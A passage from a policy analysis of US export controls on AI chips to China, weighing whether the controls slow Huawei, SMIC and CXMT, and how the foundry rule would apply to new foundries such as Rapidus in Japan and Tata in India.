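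McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei's position shows that the controls work. He notes that Huawei's new 950 has a lower TPP than its 910C, and calculates that Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. His estimate of Huawei's production now looks too low, but his main conclusion still holds because Nvidia has also grown quickly.

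Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls. The Chinese government created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and set targets for replacing foreign chips in 2015. SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips in 2021, before the United States restricted AI chip sales to all of China. Ma, writing in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who say that China will keep replacing foreign chips whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. The Chinese government has an interest in spreading that message, but if it is true, selling China more chips wouldn't stop the effort to replace them.

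Both sides are partly right, because money and customers help some parts of the industry more than others. CXMT's HBM best supports Huang's argument. Few customers would pay extra for memory from a line where most parts fail if Samsung could sell them something better. Because it can't, they order from CXMT, which gains practice and revenue. SMIC also gains customers from the foundry rule, but it can't make many more advanced wafers without more machines. Refusing to make chips for Chinese designers is therefore more likely to delay China's progress in AI chips if the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. How much that delay matters depends on how quickly AI advances and what governments do with the extra time.

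### New foundries outside China

Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese foundry, plans to start mass production at 2 nm in 2027, using technology it developed with IBM. It would give designers an alternative to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, but not a way around the rules. A leading-edge factory in Japan almost certainly contains American machines, so the foundry presumption would apply to Rapidus on the same terms as to TSMC.

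Rapidus may be more tempted than TSMC to accept a questionable order, since it has a new factory to fill and few established customers. It also has less experience spotting front companies. BIS and the Japanese government could reduce that risk by checking how Rapidus screens its customers' ownership before it starts volume production.

Tata's planned factory in the Indian state of Gujarat will make chips at 28 nm and older nodes. The presumption normally applies to chips at 16 nm and newer nodes, so Tata could accept many orders without asking how fast the chip is.
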